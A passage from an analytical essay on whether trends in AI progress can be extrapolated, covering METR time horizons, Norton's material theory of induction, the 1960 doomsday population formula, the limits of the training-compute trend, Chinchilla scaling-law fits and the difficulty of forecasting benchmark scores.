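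The new models also exceeded METR's original exponential. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about three hours a year later, a quarter of what Opus 4.6 achieved. The two-part model did no better, since its projections stay close to METR's until July 2026, according to the paper that proposed it. All three curves were too low, and an exponential can still describe the data, but only with a shorter doubling time than METR first published.

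The speed of this growth is harder to reconcile with an imminent plateau than the chart alone suggests. By the end of 2024, the leading models had passed the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a given gain in ability raises the horizon more. If the models' ability had then improved at a constant rate, growth in the horizon should have slowed, but it sped up.

Errors in the human timings could also distort the curve's shape. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly affects the doubling time. It could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and the chart understates recent growth, which would make an exponential look as if it were levelling off.

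Growth can also slow without stopping. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget. On a chart, the start of this slowdown would look the same as the approach to a ceiling. Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update shows no clear sign of either.

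### Past plateaus called too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a "sigmoid" is an S-shaped curve), the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander uses the Pennsylvania paper as his leading example of a recurrent mistake, predicting that a trend is about to level off. His other examples are United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out, and World Energy Outlook forecasts that repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off. He accepts that no process grows forever, but argues that the slowdown need not begin when someone happens to analyse the data.

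Alexander then puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will not reach some alarming level. He says they should either explain what drives the trend and why it will stop, or treat it as a black box and assume it will last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law.

He is right that "all exponentials eventually level off" can't be used to dismiss a forecast for 2029, because the levelling off could come later. But his examples are a selection of plateaus that people predicted too early, and without a count of the exponentials that people extended too far, they don't show which mistake is more common. In one of his own illustrations, the airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, so anyone who extended the trend beyond that point would have forecast speeds that were far too high.

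He also treats the paper as more of a prediction than it was. Ge and colleagues' curve failed within weeks, but their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Those forecasts are no less fragile because the curve failed, and the seven-month exponential was off by a factor of four for the same model.

Someone who forecasts a month-long horizon for a particular year bears the same burden of proof, because that forecast also depends on how the curve continues. Alexander himself says that the best way to tell how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. His example is an epidemic, where a forecaster can work from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Ge and colleagues agree, since they too leave the question of the next breakthrough to knowledge of the field.

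## What must stay true for a trend to continue

Knowing what drives a trend can justify extending it, and in the philosopher John Norton's view nothing else can. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax melt at 91°C.

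Chemists publish the melting point of an element after testing a few samples, but the same inference about wax would be unreliable. This is because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even among elements there are exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in several forms with different melting points.

Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its *material postulate*. He argues that every induction depends on one, and that no rule of induction works everywhere. If he is right, we reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion mainly by investigating the postulate. For example, we learn much more about wax in general by finding out what candle makers put in their wax than by melting more pieces of the same candle.

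The astronomers who tried a parabola first for a new comet relied on facts of this kind. Norton notes in a chapter drafted in 2025 that we start with sines and cosines for ocean tides because we know tides are cyclical.

For a growing quantity, the material postulate is roughly that the causes of past growth will keep operating at the same pace until the forecast date. A forecaster can check this by asking what the causes are, how fast each is growing and how much further each can go, none of which can be learned from small residuals.

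### Whether this only moves Hume's problem

Chemists know that elements are uniform because they generalised from the samples they had tested. That inference also needs a material postulate, which needs another to support it, and so on, so Hume's problem seems to remain.

Norton first answered that this regress is just ordinary science. When scientists are asked why they believe a fact, they cite other facts, for which they also have evidence, and the chain may end in plain observations. This did not satisfy the philosophers John Worrall and Tom Kelly. Kelly asked what anyone could have relied on just before acquiring the first piece of inductive knowledge, when people would have had only particular observations and no general fact to justify inferring anything beyond them.

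Norton (2022), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, concedes that his first answer was "too hasty". His developed answer is that investigators may begin by supposing the fact they need, but must later find independent support for it or give up both the supposition and everything they inferred from it. The support doesn't have to come from more general principles, because results in different fields can support each other. For example, physicists reject perpetual motion machines because energy is conserved, and Norton traces the evidence for that law through falling weights, steam engines, batteries and chemical reactions. Some of these lines of support are circular, but he argues that circularity does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined.

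This is a good account of how we can have reasons for any one inductive conclusion. It is less convincing against a sceptic who doubts all of them at once, because the whole network could fit every observation to date and fail tomorrow. Elliott Sober reached a similar view of induction in 1988 and thought that it did not refute Hume's scepticism. But nobody in the dispute over AI trends is that kind of sceptic, and the idea of a debt is useful to forecasters. Someone who extends a trend on the assumption that investment will keep doubling has taken on a debt, which is the need to support that assumption with evidence, and can try to find that evidence in budgets.

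### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for the number of people in the world in year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The formula divides by a power of (2026.87 − t), where t is the year, so the population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The paper gave that date a margin of 5.5 years either way.

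The curve came from a claim about people. In most species, crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. The three researchers argued that humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology and grows faster. If the growth rate is proportional to the population itself, then

dN/dt = aN², which gives N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)),

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The fitted exponent of 0.99 is very close to the 1 in this formula. On an exponential, every doubling takes equally long. On this *hyperbola*, each doubling takes half of the time that remains before t₀, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date.

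The researchers also reported that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured those errors against their own fit of 1960, not against anything that had happened, so this was not a successful hindcast. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster did not literally expect an infinite population, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He was using the equation to draw attention to population growth.

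Here is what the formula gives for the middle of each year, next to United Nations estimates, in billions:

| | 1960 | 1975 | 1987 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 28.6 |
| Population | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

For over thirty years, world population was ahead of the forecast. In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. Growth then fell behind the forecast, and on 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

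The supposed cause of the curve had failed much earlier. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.5% in 1987 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% and was about 1.8% in 1987. SEE Check (2024), a fact-checking site, attributes the slowdown mainly to falling birth rates. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the problem in the late 1970s, more than a decade before the population fell below the curve.

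Facts available in 1960 also limited how long the trend could last. Few large populations have ever had more than 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so even with no deaths, a population can hardly grow by more than 5% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from 2007 onwards.

*End of the world in 2026?* correctly objects that the model leaves out finite resources, but the forecast failed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. Births fell from about five per woman in the 1960s to fewer than 2.3 now. A critic in 1960 who predicted a slowdown because of famine would have been right that population growth would slow, but would have looked for signs of it in food supplies instead of birth rates.

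### The 3.4-month doubling of training compute

The trend that Amodei and Hernandez found in training compute lasted an even shorter time. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. From AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 to July 2025 is just under 93 months, or 27.3 doublings. The trend therefore predicts

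1.6 × 10²³ × 2^27.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest estimate for any model at the time.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend from AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 300 times |
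| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 50,000 times |

GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although it came out two and a half years later. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) concludes that the trend ended around when OpenAI published it. Growth then resumed at a slower pace. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose 1,600-fold, doubling about every six months.

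In its 2018 post, OpenAI warned that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, and that cost and physics would eventually limit the growth in AI training compute. But it also gave reasons why the growth might continue for several more years, including new AI chips and the large number of chips that companies already owned.

### Spending, price-performance and training time

The compute of a training run is

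number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × training time.

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute as 2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 0.33 × 5.5 days, or a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Chips and training time both cost money, so we can also write compute as spending multiplied by *price-performance*, the number of operations a dollar buys.

Carey cites estimates that price-performance improves tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, it would have improved by a factor of 2.6 to 18 in the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. For compute to grow 300,000-fold, spending on the largest run must therefore have grown by a factor of at least 17,000. This fits OpenAI's explanation that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Spending could grow so fast because it started with only two graphics cards running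 for less than a week.

Carey worked out how long this could last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The rest follows from a few ceilings:

- A large technology company with a research budget of $20 billion could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The United States government could keep up for 5 to 6 years if it spent 1% of GDP on one run, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.
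- Hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years.

An error in his formula makes these periods 7 to 9% too long, but this does not affect the conclusion that the trend had at most about ten years left. Around the same time, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five more years. Carey called this a bold prediction.

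Four years later, *AI and Compute*, a report by Lohn and Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the cost curve until it crossed US GDP. The crossing would come in June 2026 if prices stayed constant, in November 2026 if price-performance doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Cheaper chips delay the crossing so little because compute on this trend doubles 3.5 times a year, and doubling price-performance every four years offsets only a quarter of one doubling each year.

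The trend would have exhausted the supply of chips even sooner. By December 2025, a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If Lohn and Musser had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the date would have moved by only a year, because ten times as many chips allow 3.3 more doublings. When a trend grows this fast, a rough estimate of a limit still gives a fairly precise date for reaching it.

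The projection also depends heavily on its starting point. Lohn and Musser's trend line runs well below AlphaGo Zero, so their figures imply about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP for July 2025. That is still more than a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4, but far less than the 50,000 times in the table.

Training time can't grow indefinitely either. AlexNet took under a week to train and AlphaGo Zero about 40 days, a sevenfold increase. Suppose that the total computing speed a developer can afford doubles every T months, and that a run keeps the same chips throughout. A run of length L that must finish by a fixed date then gets compute in proportion to L × 2^(−L/T), because an earlier start means fewer or slower chips. Compute is greatest when L = T/ln 2, or about 1.44T. If affordable speed doubles once a year, a developer who plans a run of more than 17 months would get more compute by starting later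 and finishing on the same date.

Carey and CSET both saw that spending could not keep rising at that rate, but the trend broke long before it reached their limits. By the time of GPT-3, no company had spent close to $20 billion on a single training run. A limit of this kind gives the latest date a trend can end, and Carey said it might end sooner.

CSET was less successful in predicting what would come next. It expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and reported doubts about whether developers could spread training over many more chips. But by July 2025, the largest training run had used several hundred times as much compute as any before the report. Although the old growth rate was unsustainable, developers were able to sustain a doubling every six months until at least 2025.

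### Power, chips, data and latency

Spending limits the newer trend as well. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year. With Carey's range for price-performance, spending on the largest run must grow 2.2- to 3.3-fold a year to sustain that pace. If the largest run cost $500 million in 2025, the largest run would cost $500 billion sometime between 2031 and 2034.

Epoch AI examined the physical limits in 2024. It estimated the largest training run that would be possible in 2030 under each of four constraints:

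- Electric power was the tightest, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- The manufacture of advanced chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- The supply of training data was the most uncertain of the four.
- *Latency*, the delay that arises because each training step has to finish before the next one starts, would allow about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded that fourfold annual growth could probably continue until 2030. Starting from Grok 4, such growth would reach the power limit in late 2029. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute updated the power figures and expected the largest training run of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, the output of about 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors.

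This is the kind of evidence Norton's theory requires, because each constraint is a separate claim that someone can check against construction permits or factory output. But it shows only that the growth is possible. Developers would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether they do depends on how much revenue earlier models generate.

### If compute growth slows

The economist Parker Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms, and improving the algorithms takes research that also needs compute for experiments. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long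 to double.

At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, seven more doublings of the time horizon would take 49 months. If compute growth halved after two years, the remaining 3.6 doublings would take 14 months each, and the forecast would slip by just over two years. Whitfill and colleagues used a projection by OpenAI in which compute growth slows in later years, and found that a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

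The size of that delay depends on the assumed proportionality, which the past data can barely test. Compute, spending and algorithmic progress all grew over the same period, so any of them, or the date alone, would fit the horizons about equally well. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research enough to make up for missing compute. And horizon growth sped up in 2024, which fits the model only if the relevant compute sped up too. Still, the model makes explicit an assumption that is hidden in a line fitted against dates, and it shows which figures to watch.

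### When one technology takes over from another

A trend can outlast each of the technologies behind it. OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute covered several stages. From 2012 to 2014, most of the large results used between one and eight graphics chips. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, and dividing the data among more chips brought diminishing returns. New training methods and specialised chips then raised the limit on compute, so someone who had studied only the second stage would have wrongly predicted a plateau.

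Moore's law is the best-known example. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without using more power per unit of area. When this was no longer possible, clock speeds levelled off. Transistor density kept rising, because engineers found new transistor shapes and better ways to print them, and designers put several processors on each chip. CSET argues that AI compute grew partly because the expected end of Moore's law had pushed engineers towards running many chips in parallel.

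Moore's law is a less encouraging example than it first appears. Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two in 1975. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. A forecast of clock speeds made in 2000 would have failed within a few years, while a forecast of density from the same year did much better. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The trend survived because the industry kept increasing its effort, so extrapolating it assumes that effort will keep growing, which may not happen.

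We also remember Moore's law because successor technologies were ready in time to continue it, which did not happen with the 3.4-month trend. A forecaster who counts on the next technology should therefore be able to name candidates that already work in a laboratory and say who is paying to develop them. Chip makers could do this for decades, and they published shared roadmaps of the methods they expected to need. The time-horizon trend has had one clear transition so far, from larger base models to reasoning, a step that Ge and colleagues built into their two-part model.

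## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

No one can check an extension of METR's trend to 2029 until that year. Developers can test a trend in training compute much sooner, because they choose how much compute each run uses. They can train a *ladder*, a series of small models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and then train one large model to see whether it falls on the curve. They can also use the same data and training method throughout, whereas both changed across METR's series.

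In 2026 the Marin Community, an open-source project, used smaller models in its Delphi series to predict the final loss of the largest. According to its description of one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was registered in advance and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. Training the largest model took 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times as much as the largest runs used in the fit.

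The model's capabilities were much harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) used the smaller Delphi models to predict the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The true score was 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the small models' scores gave a prediction 13 percentage points too low, and the prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the final compute.

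### A formula with a floor

The most widely used scaling law for loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the five constants from 240 training runs:

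L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the model term is 482.01/6,696 = 0.072 and the data term is 2085.43/31,600 = 0.066, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.072 + 0.066 = 1.955. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The runs used to fit the formula had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the prediction extrapolates in both model size and data.

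Leaving out E makes such forecasts too optimistic. The formula gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and 2.13 for a model with ten times as many of each. A straight line through these two values on logarithmic axes predicts 1.79 for the 100-billion-parameter model, which is below E, the floor that no model can reach. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) demonstrates the error on Pythia, a public family of eight models. A power law without a floor, fitted to the five smallest, predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 nats too low (a nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms). Adding a floor reduced the average error on the three largest models from 22% to 6% on one version of the training data, and from 22% to 10% on another.

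### How the optimum moved

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI established in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along smooth curves. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that doubling the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when data and compute were plentiful. Under their power laws, loss would keep falling toward zero, although they noted that it must flatten out before getting there.

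They worked out how to divide a compute budget C between a larger model and more data from these curves. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with 1,000 times the compute should therefore train a model about 155 times larger on about 6.5 times as many tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With 1,000 times the compute, each should increase about 32-fold, which means a model a fifth as large as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, trained on five times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues used this rule to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 20 tokens per parameter.

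*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) discusses two later attempts to explain the discrepancy. One cause was that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. They left these parameters out because the trends looked cleaner without them, but the omission helped produce the wrong exponent.

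Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. They estimated the optimum by three methods, and the third, fitting the formula above, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues read the results of individual runs off the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their result agreed with the other two methods. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The uncertainty range they reported was also too narrow. It would have taken about 600,000 runs to justify, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

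The two fits can be compared at 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Loss, original fit | 2.53 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| Loss, corrected fit | 2.53 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 1.88 |

The original and corrected fits predict almost exactly the same loss for the smallest model, and their predictions differ by 0.08 for the largest. This small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because the original fit predicts that reaching a loss of 1.88 takes about a fiftieth of the compute that the corrected fit predicts.

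Even a badly wrong split of the compute budget between parameters and tokens is hard to detect from the loss. With Chinchilla's compute, 70 tokens per parameter would give a model of 37 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts that its loss would be only 0.004 higher than Chinchilla's. A power law can therefore predict loss well even when its exponent is wrong enough to imply a model half the right size.

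### How much the fit leaves open

Careful fitting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for alternative constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, because the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fits. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

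Small measurement errors also matter more as the forecast extends further. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) analyses how an error in one small model's result affects the prediction. Suppose a developer fits a simple power law to five models, each with three times the compute of the last, and extrapolates another five steps, or 243-fold. A 1% error in the loss of the largest of the five shifts the forecast by 1.6%, while the same error in the middle model shifts it by 0.2%. It can therefore be worth training the largest model in the fit several times.

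Delphi's 0.2% error is impressive by comparison. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, an error that size near 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 12%. That error was probably also smaller than the team's typical one. *Meta Models* (2026) gives the team's average error on seven larger Delphi runs as 0.018 nats, which is 0.6% to 0.9% if the losses were between 2 and 3. An ordinary Chinchilla formula fitted to the same ladder missed by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times as much.

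The choice of formula matters for other sets of runs too. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on 112 high-compute runs not used in the fit, and a different way of combining the model and data terms cut the average error from about 2.3% to 0.6%. Predicting larger models from smaller ones also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the loss of particle-physics models trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest prediction error for those five was 0.66%.

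### Holding the recipe fixed

These experiments support the narrow claim that, with a suitable formula and careful measurements, a developer who keeps the same recipe can predict loss on particular texts to within about 1% for models with 100 to 300 times the compute of those in the fit. The recipe, which Delphi kept the same throughout, includes the architecture, the mix of training data and the rules for adjusting settings as models grow.

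*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a curve's constants, which widens the forecast range the further the curve is extended, from changes in training method or data, which can alter the curve itself. Training more small models reduces only the uncertainty about the constants. The standard formula was made for models trained on plentiful text, with each passage used once. It becomes less reliable when developers run short of data and repeat text, a problem that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses.

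This condition is very restrictive for forecasts of AI progress by date, because developers change their recipes whenever they find a better one. The reasoning models of 2024 came from such a change. A ladder built in 2023 could have predicted the loss of a larger model trained with a 2023 recipe, but not how much reasoning would improve performance.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known predictions of this kind. OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of much smaller models on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

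The company also predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. For each group it predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. On this scale, an increase from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so even weak models show a trend. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

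Forecasting GPT-4's results in advance was a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards, because the results could not influence the forecast. But OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and released them only together with the results. The 15 excluded problems are presumably the ones for which smaller models' results were least informative, so the test provides little evidence about abilities that only the large model has.

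The report also includes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call *inverse scaling*. One such task is Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. It then gets a case in which a good bet lost or a bad bet won. For example, a person stakes £100 on a coin flip for a possible gain of £10, and wins. The bet was still bad, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will call it good.

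Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did better. Larger models may first get better at picking up the misleading pattern in the examples and only later become good enough to work out the expected value. If so, a forecaster who sees only models at the first stage has no data on the later improvement.

### From loss to benchmark scores

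Loss is much easier to predict than test scores, so many researchers predict loss first and use it to estimate the score. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used a ladder of small models to predict a larger model's loss on the task from its size and training data, then converted that loss into accuracy with a second curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) contrasts this with David Owen's 2024 approach of fitting accuracy directly to compute. The two-step method lets a developer see which step failed. But it combines the errors of both steps, and fitting the second curve requires models that already score above chance.

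Owen found average scores over many tasks easier to predict than scores on single tasks. We should expect this if the errors are partly independent. If a forecaster misses each of 20 tasks by about 10 points in random directions, the average will be off by only about 2. Averaging does not help if all the errors have the same cause, such as a change in training method. A safety team that wants to know when a model will acquire one dangerous skill still needs a forecast for that particular skill.

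Another approach uses existing models instead of training a ladder of smaller ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used benchmark scores to place about 100 public models from many developers on common scales of ability, then related performance on other tasks to those scales. This is much cheaper than training models and covers a wider range of recipes. But because the recipe varies between models, the approach loses the main advantage of extrapolating along compute. Newer models may do better for their compute because their developers trained them for the tests.

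*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models reach with a given amount of compute. This score stayed mostly stable over time but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. A curve fitted to older models would therefore have underestimated how well newer ones could do in mathematical reasoning.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

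They also found that the trends depend on details of the experiment. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, two sets of training data gave the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but one set looked much better than the other when they measured loss on computer code. CommonsenseQA, another test, had a clean trend in one study and an irregular trend in a second study that used fewer answer choices.

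The 39% is not an estimate of the chance that a forecast for a frontier model will succeed. The models in the earlier study had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the tasks may have been too hard for them. Some trends are also missing because the data covered a narrow range. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses, but it did in the study that covered a wider range. A developer would still have the same difficulty, because a series of small models also covers a limited range, and nobody knows in advance which tasks will follow a regular trend.

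*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports much smaller errors on 66 tasks, averaging 3.56 percentage points for logistic curves and 1.99 for a neural network trained to predict scores. This problem is easier because the network is given a model's accuracy so far in training and predicts how it will continue. A developer can use these predictions to decide whether to finish a training run, but not to estimate what a model 300 times larger could do.

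### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty of predicting such scores to this dependence on the wrong answers.

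Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 6% and the most likely wrong option 5%, with the rest spread over continuations that are not among the choices. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 10%, so the loss on that answer falls from 2.8 to 2.3, but it gives the wrong option 12% and gets the question wrong. Predicting the score requires knowing how the probabilities of all the options change with scale, which the overall loss does not show.

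This explains why OpenAI and the Marin Community based their forecasts on probabilities or pass rates where they could. These measures are smoother, but someone still has to convert them into the score users care about.

### Apparent jumps in ability

Sometimes a score stays near zero over a wide range of compute and then rises steeply, which researchers call *emergence*. The choice of measure can produce this effect on its own. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every one right, and its errors are independent:

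| Success on each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The success rate per step rises gradually. On a test that gives credit only for the complete task, scores stay near zero until that rate reaches about 80%, then climb quickly. If the test gave credit for each step, scores would rise gradually too.

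Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models' accuracy on several benchmarks stays near chance, while the probabilities they give to correct answers rise smoothly. But changing the measure does not remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues point to later work that found some breakthroughs "stubbornly emergent". Even a jump that comes from the measure can matter in practice, because a program with one wrong step may not run at all.

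Forecasting is difficult mainly because scores near zero contain so little information. On a test of 100 questions, a model that solves one question in 1,000 will score zero about 90% of the time, and a model that solves one in 100,000 will almost always score zero, so their scores usually don't show which is closer to succeeding. A curve fitted to such scores can extrapolate to almost any value. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, for a model that scored 12%.

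Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is the logistic function, C is the logarithm of compute and H is the strength of the hint. A stronger hint moves a model along the curve in the same way as more compute. Small models that score zero without help score well above zero with hints, so the hinted results can determine the constants. Setting H to zero then gives the prediction for the original test.

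Using Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, this method predicted the large model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, while the standard curve missed by 13. Across five model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. On Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points with several training runs at most compute levels and 10.2 points with only one.

These tests were retrospective, unlike the Marin Community's registered forecast, and the researchers chose their formula after seeing how the larger models responded to hints. They also excluded from their main comparison any case in which every model scored above zero. The standard method would presumably have done better on those cases, so its 21-point error was measured only on the harder ones.

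The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, because the hints come from that solution. A developer can therefore use it only to estimate when a model will solve problems that people have already solved.

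## How far ahead a trend can be carried

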